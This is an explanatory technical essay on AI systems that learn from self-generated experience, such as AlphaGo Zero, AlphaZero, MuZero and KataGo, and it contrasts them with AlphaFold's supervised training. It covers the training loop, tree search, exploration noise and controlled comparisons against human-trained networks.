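# Machine discovery without human training data: AlphaZero, AlphaFold and learning from self-generated experience

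## What it means to learn without human data

Most machine learning systems learn from human records, such as labelled photographs or games between strong players. A smaller group produces its own training data, usually by trying things and checking the results, and some of these systems have surpassed the best human work. The best known is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's London AI company. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go and started from random play. Within 24 hours it was beating a champion program in each game.

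AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, learned through supervised training on protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. This makes it different from AlphaZero, although the two are often discussed together. AlphaFold did not need records of experts at work, but it did depend on a great deal of laboratory work. The phrase "without human data" is therefore confusing unless one specifies which human contribution is missing.

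### The vocabulary, in a small game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is big enough to hold all the terms. A *policy* is the part of a system that gives each possible action a probability. On the empty board that means nine numbers that add up to one. A *reward* is the number that training tries to increase, here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, paid at the end of the game. A *value* is an estimate of the final result to expect from a given position. If $z$ is the result and both sides pick their moves by policy $p$, then the value of position $s$ is

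$$v_p(s) = E[z \mid s, \text{ both sides play } p]$$

The value of a position depends on how the players choose their moves. When two players move at random in tic-tac-toe, the first wins about 58% of games and loses about 29%. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the empty board is worth roughly +0.3 to the first player. Two perfect players always draw, so for them the same board is worth 0.

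*Supervised learning* means training a system to reproduce given answers. For noughts and crosses, this could mean collecting a few thousand games between schoolchildren and adjusting the policy so that, in each position, the move the child made becomes more probable. *Reinforcement learning* means training by trial and error. The policy plays, receives rewards, and shifts towards the moves that led to higher rewards.

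On paper the two are surprisingly close. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used one after the other to build AlphaGo, the program that went on to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The supervised step is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

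where $a$ is the move a person made. The reinforcement learning step is

$$\Delta\theta \propto z\,\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $a$ is now the program's own move, and $z$ is +1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost. So the supervised rule pushes the policy towards whatever the person did. The other rule pushes it towards its own moves in games it won and away from its own moves in games it lost. It's a crude signal (every move in a won game gets the same push, blunders included), and the blunders only fall behind over a very large number of games.

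In *self-play*, the system plays those games against itself or its earlier versions, so the number of games depends on computing power and not on the availability of human players. AlphaGo's policy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from tuning its play to a single opponent.

Learning without human data also requires a *verifier*, a procedure that checks a result without human judgement. In noughts and crosses, a few lines of code can determine who won by looking for three in a row. For software, the verifier can be a set of tests, and for mathematics, a program that checks proofs.

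The name of a training method doesn't identify the source of its data. Reinforcement learning can rely heavily on human data, because the reward doesn't have to come from a verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, fits its network to given answers much as a supervised system does, but those answers come from its own search.

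### Five places where people come in

It helps to separate five kinds of human input.

*Examples of behaviour* are records of what people did, such as the schoolchildren's games or the 30 million positions from an online Go server on which AlphaGo's policy first trained. *Judgements of quality* are records of what people thought of something, such as a teacher's marks or the comparisons used to set a chatbot's reward. *Measurements of nature* are observations of the world. There are many of these for proteins but none for noughts and crosses, because the game involves nothing in nature to measure.

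Someone also has to supply *the rules or reward*. A program can't discover through practice that three in a row wins. Samuel recognized this in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program's scoring formula included a term for having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away.

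The last kind is *the design of the learner*, which consists of the network's architecture, the search algorithm, and the settings the engineers tried and kept.

When researchers write "without human data", they normally mean without examples of behaviour or judgements of quality. The other three can still be present. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) has a title that claims more than this, but the paper lists what AlphaGo Zero still had. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. It used a particular scoring convention, because the usual human ones are not well defined if a game stops before the borders are settled. Its input was a 19 × 19 image, matched to the board, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent one. Beyond Go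 itself, the network design came from image recognition, and the team used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings on a preliminary run.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, went further by inferring the rules from play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes it as playing without any knowledge of the game rules. That is true of its search, which looks ahead using a model of the game that the network has learned. But MuZero still depends on rules that people wrote into the game environment, which lists the legal moves in the position where each search begins and reports the result of the game.

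### Why expect human data to be poor?

The papers tend to make three separate complaints about human data together. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may limit what a system can learn from it. Eight years later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek made nearly the same argument about language models, writing that human-written reasoning is hard to collect at scale, brings in human biases, and caps a model at the level of its examples.

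The simplest objection to relying on human data is that it can be scarce. This was not much of a problem for Go, where a single server provided 30 million positions. Scarcity is a bigger problem in fields where nobody has the expertise to record.

Errors in human data are harder to dismiss. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), the early AlphaGo trained on games by top amateurs, and a network that learns to predict amateurs' moves also learns their mistakes. Written reasoning more often has missing steps than errors. DeepSeek-AI points out that human solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn.

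The most interesting complaint about human data is that it limits a system to human performance. It is also the easiest to overstate, because a system that imitates people can avoid some of their mistakes. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in the AlphaGo work, told Quanta Magazine that with imitation "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans", which is too strong if taken literally. Suppose each schoolchild remembers to block a threatened line nine times out of ten. A policy that copies them, but always plays its most probable move, will block every time.

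Search can also make a program stronger than the players it imitates. AlphaGo beat champions using a search guided by a network trained to imitate ordinary strong players. The team found that this network worked better with the search than one improved by reinforcement learning, even though the improved network won more than 80% of games between the two. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning narrows down to a single best one.

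Imitation does limit discovery. If no child opens on a side square, the policy gives that opening a probability near zero, and more training on the same games will not raise it.

Human data can be scarce, contain errors, or limit a system to human-level performance, and these problems have different remedies. More data from any source helps with scarcity, and a good filter removes many errors. Only the performance limit is a reason to discard human examples that are plentiful and clean, and it takes experiments to find out whether that limit applies to a particular task.

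### Seven systems compared

The table sorts seven systems by the human input that went into them. AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

| System | Examples of behaviour | Judgements of quality | Measurements of nature | Rules or reward | Design of the learner |
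|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | None | None | Rules of Go; win or loss | Two networks, hand-made input features, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | None | Rules of Go; win or loss | One network shaped to the board, symmetries, tree search |
| MuZero | None | None | None | Legal moves at the start of each search, and results, from the game environment | Network that learns a model of the game, tree search |
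| AlphaTensor | None | None | None | Definition of a correct multiplication; fewer steps score better | AlphaZero's method, adapted to matrices |
| AlphaProof | Human text, through its language model | None | None | Proof checker; problems that people posed | Language model with AlphaZero's learning and search |
| AlphaFold | None | None | Protein structures from experiments | Error against the measured structure | Network built around protein geometry |
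| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Web text before reinforcement learning; none during it | None in the reward | None | Questions with reference answers; tests for code; a required format | Pretrained language model, fixed prompt template |

Some of these table entries are debatable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, but the model it started from had been trained on a large part of the web, which DeepSeek-AI acknowledges included a substantial amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. Its reference answers are also hard to classify. They allow a program to verify an answer by simple comparison, but most of the questions come from exams and competitions that people wrote. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct, a problem AlphaProof avoids by using a proof checker.

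AlphaFold's row differs from the others, and researchers disagree about how closely it is related to AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis named protein folding as a problem where similar techniques might pay off. Hassabis, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), describes AlphaFold as the first big scientific consequence of AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, counts AlphaTensor and AlphaProof as specialised versions of the AlphaGo recipe but doubts that AlphaFold inherits anything from it conceptually. Dean is right about the training method. AlphaGo may well have contributed people and ambition to AlphaFold, but AlphaFold did not learn by self-play. It could not have, because no short program can check whether a predicted structure matches the protein's real one.

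### From checkers to move 37

The idea of a program that improves by playing itself is almost as old as computer games. Samuel, working on an IBM 704, split his checkers program into two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after every move, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta adopted its formula. If Alpha failed about three times, the program set the leading term of Alpha's formula to zero to get it unstuck. After 28 games in one early test series, players called the program better than average.

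Samuel wrote that he had consistently resisted giving the program standard openings or other "man-generated knowledge". He was stricter than most of his successors, but he still used some human knowledge. He drew up the 38 features available to the scoring formula by hand because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. For a simpler version of the program, which memorised positions, he chose the formula by testing candidates against checkers masters' moves in published games.

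Self-play came back in the 1990s with the backgammon program TD-Gammon, but Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the most famous result of that decade, relied on hand-made evaluation and fast search. Computers took much longer to beat the best Go players. A typical Go position has about 250 possible moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes far too many possibilities to search, and nobody knew how to write down what makes a position good. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away.

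AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. People remember the match for move 37 of the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. As Dean explains, that number came from the network trained to imitate human players. It measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won, was also put at 1 in 10,000.

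The imitation network had given AlphaGo's most celebrated move, Move 37, a very low probability. The search could still choose it because that probability only determines how much the search explores a move early on. As the search continues, the estimated value of the positions the move leads to counts for more. Move 37 is decent evidence that a program can depart from human habits while still using a model of them. It doesn't show that a program could do without human games altogether, because AlphaGo had first learned from them.

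## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero generate their own training data

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues claim that expert data can limit a system's performance. They cite only a 1984 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. That is weak support for a claim about neural networks, so the case for it depended heavily on whether the team could build a stronger program without expert data.

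In 2016 Silver and colleagues tried training AlphaGo's value network, which predicts the winner, on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had AlphaGo's policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. Human records had plenty of moves to learn from but too few game results, and self-play could supply more results.

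### What the team removed from AlphaGo

AlphaGo used human games at several points, most obviously for its warm start, meaning that training began from human examples instead of random behaviour. Its reinforcement learning stage began from an exact copy of the network trained to imitate human players. But AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights, so it plays random moves at first.

AlphaGo's networks also took in handcrafted features, which were facts about the position that engineers had chosen to compute in advance. The imitation network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time with all the features, and 55.7% of the time with only the stones and recent moves. AlphaGo Zero's input is 17 grids of ones and zeros. Eight mark the current player's stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows whose turn it is. The input includes past positions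 because Go forbids certain repetitions, which can't be detected from the current position alone.

The team also removed rollouts, which are fast games that the program plays to the end from a given position to see who wins. AlphaGo scored a position by averaging its value network's output with the result of a rollout. A small, quick policy, also trained on human games, chose the rollout moves. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the main network. Dropping rollouts must have looked risky, because in the 2016 tests the version of AlphaGo that averaged the two scores won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other mixtures. Without rollouts, AlphaGo Zero has no second estimate to use if its network misjudges a position.

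AlphaGo Lee had already generated some of its own training data. Its value network learned from the results of fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself, and the team repeated this cycle several times.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the board position with its recent history, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. The policy $p$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value $v$ runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player about to move) to +1 (a certain win).

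Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible moves and spending more effort on those that look promising. One trip down the tree is a *simulation*. For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in the tree, the program stores three numbers that matter here:

- $P(s,a)$, the prior, which is the probability the network gave the move
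- $N(s,a)$, the visit count, which is how many simulations have gone through the move
- $Q(s,a)$, the average value of the positions those simulations reached

At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the move's average value in the simulations so far. $U$ is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move gets more visits. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ scales the bonus. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting $v$ to update $N$ and $Q$ for every move on the path. If the game has ended there, the program uses the score under the rules instead of $v$.

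After 1,600 simulations, the program converts the visit counts for the current position into probabilities,

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

and draws its move from them. ($\tau$ is called the temperature, and it controls how random the choice is.) The same program then searches and moves for the other side, and so on until the game ends with a result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game becomes a training example $(s, \pi, z)$, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

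$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ pulls the predicted value towards the actual result. The term $-\pi^{\top}\log p$ is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. The last term penalises large weights to discourage memorising. Its constant $c$ is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the $c$ in the search.

If $\pi$ put probability 1 on the move a human expert had played, the middle term of the loss would be the rule that trained AlphaGo to copy people. Silver and colleagues made this substitution to train a network on human moves for comparison.

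Taking the policy target from search also avoids a problem with AlphaGo's training, which reinforced every move of a won game. The target for a position comes from the search at that position and is the same whoever wins, while the final result trains only the value. A blunder by the winner is therefore not reinforced, as long as the search gave a better move more visits.

### Eight simulations by hand

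A small example shows how the search produces a better target than the network's own output. Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B. The network gives them priors of 0.7 and 0.3, but the positions they lead to have values of −0.2 and +0.4, respectively. For simplicity, assume these values stay fixed however often the search visits the positions. Let $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, let $Q$ be 0 for a move with no visits, and let the higher prior break the tie at the start.

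| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move tried | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | B | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.53 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.55 | B | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.53 | B | 2 | 6 |

In the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.15, while B, still unvisited, scores 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30. By the sixth simulation, A has gone so long without a visit that its bonus outweighs its poor value, so the search visits it again.

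The search ends with 2 visits to move A and 6 to move B. The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its new training targets are their shares of the visits, 0.25 and 0.75. With 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used, A would get only about 3% of the visits.

Policy iteration is a classic reinforcement learning method that alternates between *policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy does, and *policy improvement*, which uses those estimates to get a better policy. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy, and the games played with that search evaluate it. The network then learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the games' winners, so the next search starts from better priors and values.

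The training loop fails if the values are badly wrong. In the example, the search gave B more weight only because the network valued it at +0.4. If that value had been wrong, the network would have learned the error. The results of finished games correct the values. At the start of training, when the weights are random, the scoring of finished games is the loop's only source of information about good play.

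Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of search converges on the correct value in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This guarantee holds only as the number of simulations grows without limit, and AlphaGo Zero stops at 1,600. Silver and colleagues say only that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw network. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

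### Why the program needs noise

A program that learns from its own games can easily stop trying some moves. Suppose the network gives a strong move a prior of 0.001. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, the move's exploration bonus after 1,600 simulations is only 0.001 × √1,600 = 0.04. If another move has a steady value of 0.1, the search never tries the strong move. The strong move's training target is then zero, and the next network gives it an even lower prior.

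To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, the position where it has to move:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

The $\eta_a$ are random probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is set to put most of the weight on a small fraction of the moves. If the neglected move draws 0.1 of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.026 and its bonus can reach 1, enough to earn it a visit. If the search finds that the resulting position has a high value, it visits the move more often, and the training target records those visits. Otherwise, the search returns to other moves.

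The temperature, $\tau$, adds a different kind of variety. For the first 30 moves of each training game, $\tau$ is 1 and the program picks moves in proportion to their visits. With the counts from the example, it would play A a quarter of the time. After that, $\tau$ is close to zero and the program always plays the most visited move. The random openings produce a wide range of positions, and the later moves are strong enough to make the result informative about those positions.

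*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program based on the same loop. The paper reports that in informal tests, one poor first evaluation could stop the search from returning to a good move that the noise had led it to try. Also, most moves tried because of the noise are bad, and the visits to them end up in the training target, where they teach the network to predict bad moves. KataGo forces a minimum number of visits to each move the search has tried at the root. Before training, it subtracts the visits that the ordinary formula would not have chosen, unless the move turned out to be good.

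### Three days, then forty

AlphaGo Zero's first full run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 games a second. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a game of 150 moves would take a minute, and more than a thousand games must have been in progress at any moment. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues report that the three-day version won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

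The best network so far generated training games in batches of 25,000. Training ran at the same time, using positions sampled from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, a new copy of the network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55%, a margin meant to rule out networks that won by luck.

The program also resigned games that looked clearly lost, to save computing time. Resigning a winnable game would give the network a false result to learn from, so the team switched resignation off in a tenth of the games and used those to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

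Silver and Hassabis described this as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has disputed. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists four kinds of Go knowledge that the system still used: the rules, the Tromp-Taylor scoring convention, an input shaped like the board, and symmetry. Rotations and reflections turn each position into eight training examples. The rules also treat the two colours alike, except for the compensation points given for playing second, so the network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move.

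The team gave AlphaGo Zero no other knowledge of Go. Every earlier Go program had a built-in rule against filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn from self-play that filling them is a bad idea.

### From Go to chess and shogi

Some of these elements apply only to Go. Chess lacks Go's symmetries because pawns move in one direction and castling differs on the two sides of the board, so Silver and colleagues left symmetry out of AlphaZero altogether. Chess and shogi can also end in draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning.

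Other changes simplified the method. AlphaZero drops the 400-game trial and continually trains a single network, and the latest version plays all the games. It uses 800 simulations a move instead of 1,600. The team also reused nearly all the settings across the three games instead of tuning the search for each one. The main exception was the noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

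A chess move is harder to describe than a Go move, which is a point on the board. AlphaZero's network gives a probability to each pair of a starting square and one of 73 ways of leaving it. Of these, 56 are queen-style moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), 8 are knight's moves, and 9 are promotions of a pawn to something other than a queen. That makes 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal ones to zero. The input also has extra grids for castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. So although AlphaZero stopped using the board's symmetry, it needed more of the rules written into its inputs and outputs than AlphaGo Zero did. The team also tried a plain list of chess and shogi moves. With that list, the program trained slightly more slowly and ended up almost as strong, so the choice of encoding doesn't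 seem to have made much difference.

The 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a 1,000-game match at three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. With draws counted as half a point, it scored about 57%, a clear lead but less lopsided than the wins and losses alone. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one equipped with a strong book of opening moves. In shogi, where draws are rare, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 champion.

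These matches are hard to judge because the programs ran on different kinds of hardware that can't be precisely equated. AlphaZero used four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, while Stockfish and Elmo used 44 ordinary processor cores. The best evidence that AlphaZero didn't win only because of its hardware is that it still defeated Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time.

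AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes the best play from both sides and passes the value of the best line up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that this might suit a neural network badly, because the network's evaluations are powerful but contain occasional large errors, and a search that picks out extreme values tends to carry the largest errors to the top. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors partly cancel.

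AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 TPUs, which would have taken a single TPU more than two years. The full chess run lasted nine hours and, according to the preprint, used 44 million games. Go took much longer. The 2018 paper reports that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee 30 hours into a 13-day run, while the preprint reported 8 hours into a 34-hour run. By the later figures, the preprint's headline claim of superhuman play within 24 hours holds for chess and shogi but not for Go.

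### MuZero: learning a model to search with

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules at every step, since each simulation has to work out what position follows a move. That is fine for board games but not for problems where nobody can write down an exact simulator. MuZero replaces the calculation with a learned one, built from three functions that train together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k,\, v^k = f(s^k)$$

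The function $h$ turns recent observations $o$, such as board positions or video game screens, into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers with no predefined meaning. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The function $f$ outputs the policy and value, as AlphaZero's network does. A tree search can then run entirely on hidden states.

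To train these functions, the program takes five consecutive moves from a game it has already played and feeds them through $g$ one at a time. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares, the predicted value with the game's result, and the predicted reward with the actual reward. The loss has no term for reconstructing the board, so the hidden state only needs to contain what is useful for those three predictions.

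Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of the rules that MuZero's learned model replaces inside the search: finding the next position, finding the legal moves, and recognising the end of the game. The search can consider illegal moves below the root of the tree, but the network soon gives them almost no probability because they never occur in the games it learns from. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value.

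MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but searching with its learned model still worked as well as searching with the exact rules when both had up to 10 seconds a move.

AlphaZero's design still included a little knowledge of the rules. The network's input covers the last eight positions for Go and shogi, but the team extended this to the last 100 for chess so that the network could predict draws correctly. They chose 100 because a chess game counts as drawn after 50 moves by each side without progress, which is 100 positions.

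MuZero's larger gain was in video games. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, and it outscored R2D2 on 42 of them. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, searches positions from old games again with the newest network, which produces fresh training targets without new play. Limited to 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the main version's experience, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier system at that limit.

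Search helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the learned model is probably less accurate in Atari. Their version of MuZero also assumes that a move always has the same effect, and doesn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Open descendants

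Other groups have rebuilt the AlphaGo Zero loop several times, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on an unpublished trick. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes several of these programs. Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength after two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. Leela Zero, which people have applied to both Go and chess, runs on computing time that volunteers donate. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Zero reached superhuman strength at Go on limited hardware, partly by training the network to predict territory as well as the winner.

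KataGo starts from random play, uses no human games, and keeps AlphaGo Zero's search formula and the core of its loss function. Wu reports that it surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo.

KataGo made part of the saving by varying how deeply it searches. A game supplies a policy target for each position searched but only one result, so value training benefits from many quick games, while policy training benefits from deep searches. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a quarter of its turns and a fast one on the rest, and it trains the policy only on the turns with a full search.

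Techniques specific to Go added to the saving. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu explains that ownership identifies which part of the board went wrong, which a loss alone does not. Wu also put some game-specific input features back and found that they still speed up learning significantly. AlphaZero had succeeded without such features, but KataGo's results show how much extra computing that takes.

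KataGo varies its training games by drawing the first few moves directly from the policy and by branching off into alternative positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that these two methods made learning only marginally more efficient in an open implementation of AlphaZero playing Connect Four.

*The cost of passing* (2022) reports that several competition programs and many of the tools people use to analyse their own games are based on KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. By then, its networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times as much as in Wu's original run.

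## Controlled comparisons: the same task with and without human examples

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo became superhuman at Go without learning from human games, but this doesn't show that human games would have made them weaker. Testing that requires two programs that differ only in whether they learn from people, and few researchers have run the experiment cleanly. The existing comparisons favour self-play in Go and backgammon. In the video game StarCraft II, however, the version trained without human data ended up weaker than a built-in opponent labelled "very easy".

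### Go: one network, two sources of data

Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. After three days it predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it hadn't seen, better than any earlier published program. The team then had it play Go using a tree search, at about 0.4 seconds per move, as AlphaGo Zero did. Early in training the human-trained player was stronger, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it.

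The self-taught player won despite being worse at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves, while AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, predicted 49.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play, though it still agreed with the professionals on about half of all moves.

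The two networks also differed in how well they judged who was winning. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of professional games, but the paper's table of errors shows the reverse, with a mean squared error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero. The table is more plausible because the team had cut the weight on predicting results to a hundredth of normal to stop the human-trained network from memorising them. A search without rollouts depends entirely on the network's values, so poor judgement of positions may explain part of the human-trained network's defeat.

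The experiment also can't show which of the three complaints about human data explains the result. The KGS players were amateurs, and AlphaGo's collection of their games held only about 30 million positions, compared with more than 700 million in 4.9 million self-play games of around 150 moves each. Either problem could have held back the human-trained network, even if there is no deeper limit on what people can teach. A cleaner test would need hundreds of millions of positions from professional games, and that many don't exist.

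Silver and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning takes only a few more hours than training on expert data and ends up much stronger. As a verdict on imitation, this is well supported. But they did not publish the obvious third run, in which the AlphaGo Zero loop starts from the human-trained network and everything else stays the same. Without it, the experiment can't show whether a warm start helps, hurts or makes no difference in the end. (DeepMind later compared cold and warm starts in its AlphaDev work on sorting algorithms.)

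### What the AlphaGo matches can and can't settle

The matches between versions of AlphaGo are better known than this experiment, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of human data because the versions differ in many ways. The ratings below come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

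| Program | Human games in training | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, as a warm start | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same two-hour time limits as the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on less powerful hardware, so computing power during play can't explain the score.

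Network design can explain much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks built from plain convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero combined them in a single network with a residual design, in which blocks of layers can pass their input forward unchanged, making very deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues measured the effect by training four networks, one for each combination of the two choices, on the same 2 million self-play games. The residual design added over 600 Elo, and combining policy and value added about another 600.

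All four networks learned from identical data, so these gains did not come from removing human games. If the gains add up, they account for about 1,200 of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero in the table. The top-rated AlphaGo Zero also had a network twice as deep as the one in this test and trained for 40 days, which leaves little of the gap to attribute to the absence of human games.

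AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison because it had the same architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 with two hours per side, close to the win rate of about 87% implied by their 327-point rating gap.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Master was first trained on human games, took AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features as input, and used rollouts. Any of these differences could have made it weaker. Rollouts had helped the 2016 program, but a program with a much better value network may gain little from averaging the network's evaluation with the result of a fast, poorly played game.

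Master is more useful as evidence against the idea that learning from human examples strictly limits a program to human-level play. It began by imitating human players, then trained by reinforcement learning and won 60 games in a row against the world's best professionals.

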